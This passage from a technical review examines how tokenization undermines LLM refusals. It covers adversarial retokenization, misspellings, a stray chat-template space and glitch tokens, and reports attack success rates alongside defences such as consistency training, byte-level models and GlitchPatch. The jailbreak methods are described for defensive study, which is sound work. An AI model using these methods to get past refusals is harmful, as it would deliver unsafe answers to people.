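|---|---|---|
| the refusal direction | 78.7% | 5.0% |
| a random direction of the same size | 0% | 92.5% |

The random direction is a control to check whether any large disturbance would stop the model from answering properly. It left nearly all the unsafe responses in place.

The model could therefore still refuse once the signal was present. Adversarial retokenization seems to prevent the earlier steps from triggering the later ones that produce a refusal, but to leave those later steps intact. So a possible repair is to make the signal appear for every tokenization of a request, and Wolf and colleagues later trained the model to do roughly that.

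Steering is not a usable defence, because at the same strength it also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts. This limits what the experiment can prove, since a direction strong enough to cause those refusals might stop unsafe answers that had some other cause. Still, the experiment and the probe results together make a missing refusal signal the most likely explanation. Wolf and colleagues ran the probes and the steering test only on OLMo-2-7B, so other models may fail differently.

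### Misspellings

Retokenizing a request requires control over the token ids, which downloaded models and some programming interfaces allow but most text interfaces do not. An attacker with that control does not need the model's output probabilities, because random splits sometimes work.

Misspellings don't require such control, because they change the text itself, and the standard tokenizer then usually breaks the misspelled word into smaller pieces. Wolf and colleagues made eight random character substitutions in each of 200 harmful requests and encoded the results normally. Unsafe responses from OLMo-2-7B rose from 0% to 19.5%, close to the 22.8% for random retokenization.

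The similar rates fit the idea that models treat split words as misspellings, and a training result also supports it. After Wolf and colleagues trained the model to respond consistently to retokenized requests, eight substitutions produced unsafe responses at most 1.0% of the time, although the training had included no misspellings. Unlike splitting a word, misspelling it also removes information. A reader can often work out the intended word, but a keyword filter may miss it, and the model may recover a different one.

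Random substitutions imitate human typing only crudely, because people tend to make particular kinds of mistakes. The result still shows that safety tests with perfectly spelled requests can overstate how reliably a model refuses.

### A stray space in the template

One extra character in the wrong place can change whether a model refuses a request. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024, *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*) discovered this when an error in another experiment added a space to the end of a chat template, just before the model's reply. They then tested eight small open models with 100 harmful requests from AdvBench.

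| Model | Harmful responses, normal template | With one extra space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

Lin and colleagues trace the effect to how tokenizers handle spaces. Tokenizers normally combine a space and the word after it into a single token, so a space on its own is rare in training text. When they tokenized 10,000 samples of web text, the token after a lone space was most often a number. A lone space at the end of the template therefore makes the reply more likely to start with a number. Many of the affected models began with a number, typically the first item of a list, instead of a refusal.

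This explanation also accounts for one of the exceptions, Llama-2, which normally starts every reply with a space and so has been trained to continue after one. Lin and colleagues tried to reproduce this in Vicuna-7B by fine-tuning it on 1,000 example answers that began with a space. The extra space then produced harmful responses 23% of the time, compared with 99% after fine-tuning on the same answers without the leading space. Punctuation marks in the same position could still stop the retrained model from refusing.

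The rates are rough because Lin and colleagues counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as harmful. They checked 80 responses by hand, and the rule had classified 74 correctly. The models are also old. Users can't add the space from an ordinary chat window because it comes after their message. A developer is more likely to add it accidentally while editing a template.

Wolf and colleagues made a mistake of this kind in their first evaluation. Their code left a newline out of OLMo-2's chat template during the search and generated replies without marking the start of the assistant's turn. After they corrected the template and repeated the attacks, the success rate of adversarial retokenization fell from 56.5% to 40.0%.

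## Training and model designs that reduce dependence on tokenization

Adding a refusal direction to OLMo-2-7B's activations restored most of its refusals but also made the model refuse harmless requests. A developer can instead train the model to treat every tokenization of a request like the canonical one, which Wolf and colleagues call consistency training. This training cut the success rate of adversarial retokenization on OLMo-2-7B from 40.0% to between 2.0% and 3.8%.

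### Consistency training

The method uses two copies of the same model. The reference copy stays fixed and always receives the canonical prompt. The student copy receives retokenized versions of the prompt and is trained to match the reference's behaviour. Nobody has to label prompts or write example answers, because the reference's behaviour is the target. This also means that if the reference would answer a harmful request, the student learns to answer it too.

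Training on one prompt takes four steps:

1. Software samples eight random tokenizations of the user's text, which have 3.62 times as many tokens as the canonical one on average. The chat template stays canonical.
2. The reference reads the canonical prompt and, in most versions of the method, writes a reply of up to 128 tokens.
3. For each tokenization i, a penalty dᵢ measures how far the student departs from the reference. A further penalty, d₀, does the same for the student on the canonical prompt.
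4. The loss combines d₀ with the two largest of the eight other penalties:

L = (d₀ + the two largest dᵢ) / 3

Including d₀ keeps the student's ordinary behaviour from drifting. Using only the two worst tokenizations saves computation and had no detectable effect on robustness.

The output-based penalty compares the two models' predictions. Both models receive the reference's reply and predict each of its tokens in turn:

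D(output) = Σⱼ Σᵥ pⱼ(v) · log( pⱼ(v) / qⱼ(v) )

Here j indexes positions in the reply and v indexes tokens in the vocabulary. The reference assigns token v the probability pⱼ(v) given the canonical prompt, and the student assigns it qⱼ(v) given a retokenized one. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose the reference starts its reply with a refusal 90% of the time and with "Sure" 10% of the time, while the student's rates are 30% and 70%. The penalty at that position is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. A simpler variant, cross-entropy, uses only the probability that the student assigns to the token the reference generated.

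The representation-based penalty compares activations instead:

D(representation) = average over ℓ and j of ‖s(ℓ, j) − r(ℓ, j)‖² / ‖r(ℓ, j)‖²

The vectors r(ℓ, j) and s(ℓ, j) are the activations of the reference and the student at layer ℓ and position j, and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. The division keeps the later layers, where activations are larger, from dominating the average. The main version covers every layer but only the last token of the prompt, so it can be computed without a reply. Another version also covers the positions in the reply.

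### Why the reply stays canonical

Training could also retokenize the text that the model learns to predict, but this has a cost. Let X be a text, T a tokenization of it that the training software samples from a distribution q, and P the model's probabilities. Wolf and colleagues' first proposition splits the average loss into three parts:

E[−log P(T)] = E[−log P(X)] + E[H(q(·|X))] + E[KL(q(·|X) ‖ P(·|X))]

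The first part of the loss comes from predicting the text itself. The second is the tokenizer's entropy, the uncertainty about which tokenization of the text it will produce. No model can remove this part, because the text doesn't determine the tokenization. The third is the mismatch between the probabilities that the tokenizer and the model assign to each tokenization, which training can reduce to zero.

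Suppose the next word is "cat" and a model gives it a probability of 1/8. The loss on the word is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. "Cat" has four segmentations if every substring is in the vocabulary.

- If training always uses the canonical form, the entropy is 0 and the loss can be as low as 3 bits.
- If it picks each of the four forms equally often, the entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the loss can't fall below 5.
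- If it picks the canonical form 70% of the time and the others 10% each, the entropy is about 1.36 bits and the minimum is 4.36.

At first, a model that has only seen canonical text has a loss well above the minimum. If it puts 97% of the word's probability on the canonical form and 1% on each of the other three, its loss under equal sampling is about 8 bits, of which 3 come from the mismatch between these probabilities and the equal sampling. Training removes the mismatch by teaching the model to write "cat" in all four ways.

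The second proposition covers the case where only the prompt changes. Let Z be the prompt's text, t a random tokenization of it, X the continuation, c(X) the continuation's canonical tokenization, and μ the true distribution of continuations:

E[−log P(c(X)|t)] = H(X|Z) + E[KL(μ(·|Z) ‖ P(·|t))] + E[−log P(c(X)|X, t)]

H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about what comes next given the prompt, and it is present in any training. A perfect model can bring the other two terms to zero by predicting the right text and always using its canonical tokenization. The tokenizer's entropy does not appear because the way a prompt is split carries no information about its continuation. Retokenizing the prompt therefore changes neither the minimum loss nor the model that reaches it. This result applies only to the best possible model, so a real model can still lose accuracy during such training.

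### Effect on refusals

Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B on 5,600 prompts, of which 1,547 were harmful requests from AdvBench and the rest were ordinary instructions. They then ran a new search for adversarial tokenizations against each trained model, using 200 AdvBench requests held out of training. They checked for excessive refusals with 250 questions from the XSTest benchmark that are safe but look harmful.

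| Training | Attack success, most likely reply | Attack success, sampled replies | Safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40.0% | 45.8% | 6.5% |
| cross-entropy, canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% |
| ordinary fine-tuning on retokenized prompts | 2.0% | 6.2% | 23.5% |
| consistency, cross-entropy | 3.0% | 7.3% | 8.5% |
| consistency, KL | 2.0% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| consistency, last-position activations | 3.8% | 3.3% | 6.4% |

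The data don't show which consistency objective is best. Repeated training runs with the activation objective gave attack success rates from 1.0% to 8.0%, a wider range than the differences between objectives. Small differences in the last column also mean little, because the keyword search used to detect refusals missed some. Ordinary fine-tuning, which used written answers and sampled refusals as targets, blocked the attack about as well as the consistency objectives did. Its 23.5% refusal rate came from one run, and two others gave 9.2% and 11.0%.

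The held-out requests resemble the training requests, so results on them probably overstate how well the method works. On Llama-3.2-3B, KL training lowered attack success with sampled replies from 39.4% to 2.2% on AdvBench, but only from 32.4% to 16.1% on requests from a different collection, WildJailbreak.

Both kinds of training also made the refusal signal easier to detect under attack. The refusal probe recognised only 20 of 63 attacked requests on the untrained model, but 58 after KL training and 62 after activation training, even though the tokenizations were chosen to defeat each model individually. Because the probe did not change, the signal must lie along the same directions in the activations as before training.

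### What the training data must include

Training on harmless prompts alone left attack success at 31.5%. It closed about three quarters of the distance between the model's last-layer representations of the retokenized harmful requests and those of their canonical versions, but the refusal probe still detected only 21 of the 63 attacked requests. A model can match the reference on harmless prompts without preserving the signal that triggers a refusal, so the training must include prompts that the reference refuses. Training on harmful prompts alone led the model to refuse 46.5% of ordinary instructions.

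The splits also have to be deep. When Wolf and colleagues used a sampler that added only 28% more tokens, the KL objective reduced attack success to 16.5%, compared with 2.0% for the deeper splits. Training on a few split words apparently doesn't teach a model to handle a request in which nearly every word is split.

Under the KL objective, extra tokenizations do not make up for having fewer prompts. Attack success on Llama-3.2-3B was 20.6% when training used an eighth of the prompts and eight times as many tokenizations of each, compared with 2.2% when it used the full set. When training instead matched activations at the end of the prompt and throughout the reply, attack success was 1.3% in both cases.

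Developers who fine-tune a model may make it more vulnerable to the attack without noticing. Fine-tuning OLMo-2-7B on ordinary instructions with canonical tokens raised the attack's success rate from 40.0% to 50.0%.

### Other attacks and lost accuracy

Consistency training also protected against misspelled requests, but only if the training included harmful prompts. When trained on harmless prompts alone, the model gave unsafe answers to 26.5% of the misspelled requests, compared with 19.5% without consistency training.

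The results were less consistent for two attacks that use an automated search to change the text. BEAST adds a string of tokens to the end of a request, and Charmer substitutes characters within it. The table shows success rates for the most likely reply, and its last column shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The OLMo figures for retokenization differ slightly from those above because they come from separate searches.

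| Model and training | Retokenization | BEAST | Charmer | GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, none | 40.0% | 65.5% | 50.0% | – |
| KL | 2.8% | 81.6% | 41.6% | −3.3 |
| last position | 3.2% | 45.5% | 46.7% | −4.7 |
| last position and reply | 4.0% | 74.5% | 36.5% | −4.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 32.0% | 41.0% | 48.0% | – |
| KL | 0.5% | 22.5% | 17.0% | −7.5 |
| last position | 1.5% | 17.0% | 36.5% | −2.4 |
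| last position and reply | 0.5% | 29.5% | 18.0% | −2.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, none | 38.5% | 46.5% | 8.5% | – |
| KL | 9.5% | 73.5% | 3.5% | −9.2 |
| last position | 4.0% | 24.5% | 15.5% | −54.1 |
| last position and reply | 9.5% | 76.0% | 2.5% | −7.7 |

KL training made BEAST more successful on two of the three models, so a developer who tested only retokenization could release a model that is easier to attack in another way. Matching activations at the last position was the only objective that lowered BEAST's success on all three.

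On Gemma, however, much of that improvement comes from Wolf and colleagues counting degenerate text, such as one token repeated over and over, as safe. The trained model answered 41% of the BEAST prompts with such text. About 42% of its coherent replies were unsafe, not far below the untrained model's 46.5%. The training also removed most of Gemma's mathematical ability. It lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 29.3 points, even though the loss on GSM8K was small.

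The method is therefore a good defence for small models against the attack it was built for, but its drawbacks depend heavily on the objective. Also matching activations over the reply lost the least accuracy on Llama and Gemma, but left Gemma and OLMo more vulnerable to BEAST.

### Random splitting during training

Researchers began training models on random segmentations mainly to improve translation and spelling. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) skips each available merge with some probability, usually 0.1, while encoding the training text. A probability of 0 gives the standard tokenization, and 1 gives single characters. After training, the model receives standard tokens.

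*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that is easier to add to an existing model. It starts from the canonical tokens, picks one at random, replaces it with two smaller tokens from the vocabulary, and repeats. This avoids a problem with BPE-dropout, which can produce intermediate pieces that are no longer in the model's vocabulary. The goal was to teach models about letters, which token ids don't reveal. A small model trained with StochasTok learned to answer questions such as "which word has the most n's?" with almost perfect accuracy, while one trained on standard tokens did not.

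StochasTok splits one token into two at a time, so it can't produce every segmentation. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, give the example of "revolution" split into "re", "vol" and "ution". All three pieces are in the vocabulary, but StochasTok can't produce this split because neither "revol" nor "volution" is. Their own method samples evenly from all segmentations with a given number of splits. They fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on spelling questions, then searched for the tokenizations that harmed it most. These tokenizations reduced accuracy from 94% to 6.1% after standard fine-tuning, but only to 69.6% after fine-tuning with their method.

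Even showing a model a few split examples in the prompt helps a little. With ten such examples, a larger Llama model answered 80.7% of heavily split spelling questions correctly, compared with 72.3% when the examples were tokenized canonically. The gain was small on most other benchmarks. Steger and colleagues tested only question answering, not whether refusals improve.

Wolf and colleagues did test refusals, and the results support their first proposition. They applied StochasTok to both prompts and answers in their training data, at increasing splitting rates. A rate of 0.3 means about three attempted splits for every ten tokens.

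| Splitting rate | Attack success | Non-canonical output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 37.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.3 | 20.5% | 5.9% |
| 1.7 | 11.5% | 83.7% |
| 2.7 | 8.0% | 92.3% |
| 5.5 | 4.5% | 42.2% |

At the highest rate, StochasTok protected refusals almost as well as consistency training, but 42% of the model's output tokens were non-canonical, and slightly lower splitting rates were worse still. When only the prompts were split, the non-canonical share stayed below 0.1%. When Steger and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model from scratch on split text, its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts what comes next, rose from 29.77 to 53.06.

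Splitting only the prompts avoids both problems in principle and also works with simpler training. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* uses retokenized text as extra training data to improve accuracy in many languages. Wolf and colleagues adapted its sampling method to their prompts and got an attack success rate of 20.0%, or 12.0% with deeper and more even splits. Training on the same number of identical copies gave 49.0%.

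### Generating only canonical tokens

A model with standard training also sometimes writes non-canonical tokens. Serving software can prevent this by blocking any token that would make the output non-canonical. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) arrived at this idea through a billing problem, which they describe in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*. Qwen2.5-7B translated the same English sentence into the same German text twice, once in 26 tokens and once in 28, so a customer charged by the token would have paid 7.7% more the second time.

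They proved that under the common tokenization methods, a sequence that has become non-canonical stays that way whatever follows. In GPT-2, "tha" followed by "n" is non-canonical because the tokenizer merges the two into "than", and no later token can repair this. The software therefore has to check only the next token:

1. It adds random noise to the model's score for every token, in such a way that taking the highest result is equivalent to ordinary random sampling.
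2. It takes the highest-ranked token, joins its text to that of the previous token, and encodes the result again.
3. If the same two tokens come back, it accepts the new one. Otherwise it moves down the ranking and tries again.

The first candidate usually passes, so the method adds little time. In tests on German text, between 5% and 29% of ordinary outputs were non-canonical, depending on the model and task. Blocking them lowered the quality scores by at most 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is within the margin of error.

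Vieira and colleagues independently developed the same idea, along with a version that builds the restriction into the model and then fine-tunes it. The simple version improved Llama-3.1-8B's predictions by about 1% on a set of Wikipedia articles. They also found an exception to the rule that a non-canonical sequence never becomes canonical as more tokens are added. GPT-2's tokenizer merges two line breaks into one token at the end of a text but keeps them separate when a word follows, so two separate line breaks can become canonical once a word is added. A filter that doesn't account for this blocks legitimate output, so they had to add a list of exceptions.

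Canonical generation helps oversight because a reviewer with only the transcript and the tokenizer can recompute exactly which tokens the model wrote. Training software that stores replies as text and encodes them again before updating the model can also recover the exact tokens. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) discusses how re-encoding can otherwise train a model on tokens it never produced. The fine-tuning attack in *FragToken* (2026) makes a model write in needlessly small pieces, which raises the cost of running it. Canonical generation would block this attack too, but it does not address non-canonical prompts.

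### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model reads text as UTF-8 bytes instead of word pieces from a learned vocabulary, so "thanks" is always the same six numbers. The drawback is that the model has to process several times as many units.

Recent byte-level models have narrowed the gap with tokenizer-based ones. *Bolmo* (2025) describes openly released byte-level models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, made by converting existing models instead of training from scratch. They match or surpass comparable tokenizer-based models and run almost as fast. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Byte Language Models* that byte models outperform tokenizer-based ones as size increases, though they need more computation.

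Byte-level models are also more robust to altered text. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) compares 7-billion-parameter models on programming problems before and after small changes to the prompts. The tokenizer-based model's success rate fell from 32.9% to 14.9%, and the byte-level model's from 26.2% to 18.7%. Changes to spaces and indentation accounted for the largest difference. A hybrid model trained mostly on tokenized text fell from 32.9% to 19.1%.

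Reading bytes removes the ambiguity that adversarial retokenization exploits, because each text has only one byte sequence. It also nearly removes the problem of rare vocabulary entries, because only 256 byte values exist and most are common in any large collection of text. Thirteen of the values never appear in valid UTF-8, so they can reach the model only if someone feeds it numbers directly instead of text.

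Some word boundaries remain in byte models. Wang and colleagues found that these models learn to gather information at certain positions, much as a tokenizer marks the ends of pieces. Bolmo groups bytes inside the model, and its users can change how coarse the groups are. Someone running such a model could perhaps weaken its refusals by changing the groups, as attackers now do by changing the tokens.

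Other problems remain in byte models. An invisible tag character is four bytes that the model reads and a person doesn't see. The Latin a is one byte and the Cyrillic а is two, so a byte model receives different numbers for letters that look identical. A chat template still needs markers between messages, and the software must still keep users from forging them. Byte models also introduce a new problem because they can write byte sequences that aren't valid text. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) examines how much training a model needs to avoid this.

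Developers can also make smaller changes that keep the tokenizer. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) computes each token's embedding from its bytes, so similarly spelled tokens start out with similar vectors, but a text still has many possible tokenizations. Another method calculates exact byte-level probabilities from a tokenizer-based model without retraining it. When Altıntaş and colleagues tried this on one of their models, 40 examples took several hours, compared with a few minutes for a normal test.

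No published study appears to have measured refusals or jailbreaks on byte-level models. Their tolerance of altered text suggests that misspellings might weaken their refusals less. However, Wolf and colleagues' model trained on harmless prompts shows that refusals can fail even when a model processes damaged text more consistently. Bolmo's conversion method also works on models that have already had safety training, so researchers could give a model the same harmful requests, spelled correctly and incorrectly, before and after conversion and compare its refusals.

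## Glitch tokens

A canonical tokenization can also mislead a model if it contains a token that the model never properly learned. In an example from Tang and colleagues, who developed a repair method called GlitchPatch, a model describes "fortawesome", which is a glitch token, as a game about building forts. The same model correctly describes an icon library when a space in the middle of the name splits it into ordinary tokens.

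### Where they come from

In February 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that GPT models could not repeat certain strings. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit user name that has its own token in GPT-2's vocabulary. *Glitch Tokens*, a reference page by CronoDAS and Arnold on the AI Alignment Forum, defines such tokens only by their anomalous output, without specifying the cause or how anomalous the output has to be.

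Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, trace glitch tokens to a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller collection of text. A string that is common in that collection gets its own token. If the string is rare in the model's training text, the token's embedding hardly changes from its starting values, and the model learns almost nothing about the token.

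Models that share a tokenizer provide good evidence for this explanation. The developers of GPT-NeoX-20B trained the model and its tokenizer on the same text collection, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only about 1% of their suspected tokens as under-trained. In OLMo, which uses that tokenizer but was trained on different text, they confirmed about 18%. SolidGoldMagikarp failed their test in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2.

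Byte-pair encoding also produces possible glitch tokens because it keeps the pieces it merged into longer tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary includes "TheNitrome", a piece of the user name "TheNitromeFan". The tokenizer nearly always merges this piece into the full name, so the model rarely receives it alone.

The vocabulary OpenAI has used since GPT-4o contains many Chinese advertising phrases. According to 爱范儿's *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the text used to build the tokenizer included many gambling, pornography and piracy sites. These sites repeat the same phrases so often that the phrases became tokens. The article cites a conference paper that found that 96 of the 100 longest Chinese tokens were such phrases. Developers usually filter out advertising before they train the model, but the tokens stay in the vocabulary.

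### Finding them in the embeddings

Land and Bartolo's method identifies undertrained tokens by their embeddings. In a model with separate input and output embedding tables, a token that never appears in the training input gets no useful updates to its input embedding. Many training procedures also apply weight decay, which shrinks all values slightly at each step. The token's input embedding therefore stays short or shrinks towards zero, and the method can detect it by its small length, or norm.

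The output table needs a different measure, because training changes every row of it at every step. A token that is never the correct next token only ever receives updates that make it less likely, so all such tokens end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the output vectors of entries known to be unused, which gives a reference vector u, and measure how far each token's vector eᵢ points away from it:

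distance(i) = 1 − (eᵢ · u) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

A small distance makes a token suspect. The most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary is then tested with prompts that lead a model to repeat a word. A token counts as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt.

This shortcut was checked on OLMo, whose training data are public. Both measures closely followed how often each token had appeared in training. Testing 49,575 tokens confirmed 191 as glitch tokens, and the shortlist of 993 contained 175 of them.

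The method is less helpful for OpenAI's gpt-oss. About 936 of the model's roughly 200,000 input embeddings have very low norms, but these belong to reserved entries, a few single bytes and one strange byte sequence. Ordinary text almost never produces them. The advertising phrases are among the tokens with the highest norms, along with Thai football terms and words from languages such as Abkhaz and Armenian.

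GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer as gpt-oss, so the open model's embeddings can be used to find candidate glitch tokens to test on GPT-5. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 produced a Malayalam word for "people". GPT-5 and the gpt-oss models could identify and translate some of the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest embedding norms, but failed on many others. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, got all 50 right, so the difficulty comes from the tokens rather than the phrases.

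The cause of these high norms is unclear. If the tokens had never appeared in training, weight decay should have shrunk their norms, as it did for the reserved entries. At least some of the tokens probably did appear, but too rarely for the models to learn them well.

### Finding them by testing the model

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a broader set of tests, in which a model has to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, give examples from DeepSeek-V3, which counted two characters in "ennettuna" and spelled "ispiele" as e-x-i-m-p-l-e.

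The second error suggests that DeepSeek-V3 knew roughly what "ispiele" meant but not which letters it contained, since the fragment is the end of *Beispiele*, the German for "examples". GPT-5 made a similar mistake when it replaced "population" with "people". A model can evidently learn a token's meaning and still fail to spell it or count its letters. These tests therefore flag many tokens that are not undertrained.

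Running three tests on every vocabulary entry takes a long time, so researchers have tried to narrow the search. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* reports that glitch tokens cluster in the embedding space, and searches those clusters first. *GlitchProber* (2024) trains a simple classifier on the activations from a small sample of tokens, then uses it to screen the rest.

### Why the counts differ so much

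Land and Bartolo typically find that 0.1 to 1% of a vocabulary is under-trained. Tang and colleagues count 11.9 to 19.5% as glitch tokens, because they include every token on which the model fails any of the three tests. The table compares definitions on two versions of Llama with equally large vocabularies.

| Model | Definition | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | suspicious embedding, and probability below 1% in every repetition prompt | 556 | 0.4% |
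| Llama-3.1-8B | fails to repeat the token | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | fails to repeat or spell it | 16,579 | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters | 22,026 | 17.2% |

Even two tests that both ask a model to repeat a token can disagree widely. Fan and colleagues found 4,743 glitch tokens in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 in Llama 2 7B. Fan and colleagues used one prompt and counted any unexpected output as a failure. Land and Bartolo tested only a shortlist of tokens and confirmed a glitch only if the model gave the correct token a near-zero probability in several prompts. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 40% and a wrong one 50% fails the first test but easily passes the second.

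A model's general ability also affects how many tokens it fails on. Llama-3.1-70B has the same vocabulary as the 8B model but fails on 12.4% of it instead of 17.2%. Tang and colleagues argue that failures to count characters are mostly specific to particular tokens, since the models count correctly for at least 80% of the vocabulary. But the characters in long and unusual words are harder to count, so some of these failures probably reflect weak counting ability in general.

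Estimates of how often glitch tokens occur in real text also conflict. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* puts them at more than 2% of the tokens in three datasets, which would mean several on a typical page. Tang and colleagues found a glitch token in only 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks. The first study is older and tested earlier models, which may have failed on more of the common words. A token that is common in ordinary text is unlikely to be under-trained.

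### Effect on unsafe answers

Tang and colleagues tested whether glitch tokens weaken refusals in three models. For each model, they inserted a randomly chosen glitch token into each of 1,000 harmful requests. They ran the requests with and without GlitchPatch, which replaces the glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell the same text. They used another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, to judge the answers, and its judgments matched those of two human reviewers in 93% of a sample of 100.

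| Model | Unsafe answers, original | Unsafe answers, after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3% | 4.1% |
| Average | 23.4% | 6.1% |

Tang and colleagues report no results for the same requests without glitch tokens. The models might have answered some of those requests anyway, so the full 23.4% can't be attributed to glitch tokens.

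The drop of 17.3 points is easier to interpret because the repair replaces only the ids of glitch tokens and leaves the text unchanged, so the difference comes from how the inserted string is tokenized. The extra splitting is unlikely to explain the improvement, since Wolf and colleagues found that splitting words in unusual ways tends to weaken refusals.

The remaining 6.1% could come from tokens that the repair did not fix, from the effect of a strange string in the middle of a request, or from the models' normal failure rate. Two more runs, one with the glitch token removed and one with a rare but well-learned word in its place, would help separate these causes.

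*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, reports a much higher average unsafe rate of 96.36%, which their own repair, GlitchEdit, reduced to 2.87%. The GlitchPatch test follows the earlier procedure, but the unsafe rate before repair was 23.4%. Much of the difference may be because the earlier paper describes deliberate ways of exploiting glitch tokens, while the later test drew its tokens at random. If so, 96.36% is closer to what an attacker could achieve and 23.4% to the effect of a typical glitch token. The researchers also found that the same tokens could affect models with other tokenizers, and reported their results to nine providers.

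### Why deleting merge rules backfires

Tang and colleagues tried to stop Llama-3.1-8B's tokenizer from producing glitch tokens by deleting the merge rules that form them. This fixed about 8,100 glitch tokens but broke about 10,300 normal ones, so the share of faulty tokens rose from 17.2% to 18.9%.

Deleting merge rules also breaks normal words because they need the same merges. For example, "Infrastructure" needs the merge that forms "rastructure". Deleting more rules to split the glitch tokens into smaller pieces broke even more normal tokens and didn't reliably fix more glitch tokens.

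### How GlitchPatch works

GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer alone and changes the ids afterwards. It relies on models' ability to understand non-canonical text, but it chooses the split separately for each glitch token. Before the model goes into service, software builds a table of replacements:

1. For each glitch token, it finds sequences of normal tokens that decode to the same bytes, with at most eight extra tokens.
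2. It ranks them with a quick score, based on how often the model fails on each piece and on each pair of neighbouring pieces, and keeps the best eight.
3. It puts each of these into full prompts. A candidate must pass three tests of repetition, spelling and counting, and then receives a score from twelve more.
4. It takes the candidate with the highest score and tests it with four new prompts. If any of them fails, the glitch token stays as it was.

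The score in step 3 is

U = (fixed / 12) − 2 × (broken / passed before) − 0.02 × (extra tokens / 8)

where "fixed" counts the tests that the model now passes and "broken" those that it no longer does. Suppose a model passes four of the twelve tests with the glitch token. A split that adds two tokens, fixes six tests and breaks none scores 0.5 − 0 − 0.005 = 0.495. If it also breaks one of the four, the score falls to −0.005. GlitchPatch requires a score above 0.05, so it would reject the second split even though it fixes six tests.

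When a message arrives, the tokenizer encodes it as usual. The software then looks up each token ID in the table and swaps any that have a replacement. This adds less than 0.1% to the average response time.

GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens across ten models, ranging from 80.5% to 91.0% by model. Under the narrowest definition of a glitch token, which counts only failures to repeat the token, the average was 82.2%. Undoing the last merge of every glitch token, instead of choosing a split for each one, fixed only 38 to 44% on the three models where Tang and colleagues tried it.

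No normal token became faulty, as expected, because the software never changes a normal token's id. Benchmark questions that contain glitch tokens are a better test of side effects. GlitchPatch changed the result on 7 of 489 such questions, improving five and worsening two.

Tang and colleagues also tested the repair on more realistic tasks. Five models answered questions about a name, copied a sentence and completed code, each with a glitch token in the text. The repair raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%, so many errors remain even though it fixes most of the tokens by its own three tests.

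About 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B have no usable replacement because they are single bytes or other short pieces that no combination of normal tokens can reproduce. The table also works for only one version of a model, so developers have to rebuild it after any further training. That took about 20 minutes to two hours on eight A100 processors.

### Repairs inside the model

Other methods keep the glitch token and change how the model processes it. GlitchProber identifies neurons in the later layers that are almost always active, or almost always inactive, for normal tokens. When a glitch token disturbs these neurons, GlitchProber resets them to their usual values. GlitchEdit blends the glitch token's embedding with those of nearby normal tokens.

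GlitchCleaner adds small trainable matrices to the model's later layers, amounting to less than 0.1% of its parameters. Fan and colleagues train these matrices on glitch tokens paired with the correct answers. They are active only when the prompt contains a known glitch token.

| Method | What it changes | Fix rate in its developers' first test | Fix rate in the GlitchPatch comparison | Unsafe answers |
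|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | – | 23.4% |
| GlitchProber | activations | 50.06% | 24.63% | 21.2% |
| GlitchEdit | embeddings | – | 58.39% | 8.8% |
| GlitchCleaner | added matrices | 86.88% | 70.73% | 15.6% |
| GlitchPatch | input ids | 85.10% | 85.10% | 6.1% |

The rival methods do worse in the GlitchPatch comparison than in their developers' own tests. The tests use different models and definitions of a glitch token, and Tang and colleagues had to adapt each method themselves. GlitchCleaner's original figure may also be inflated, because its training data include the prompts that Fan and colleagues use to identify glitch tokens.

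Fixing more glitch tokens does not always prevent more unsafe answers. GlitchCleaner fixes more of them than GlitchEdit but leaves nearly twice as many unsafe answers. Developers who repair glitch tokens for safety should therefore measure refusals directly.

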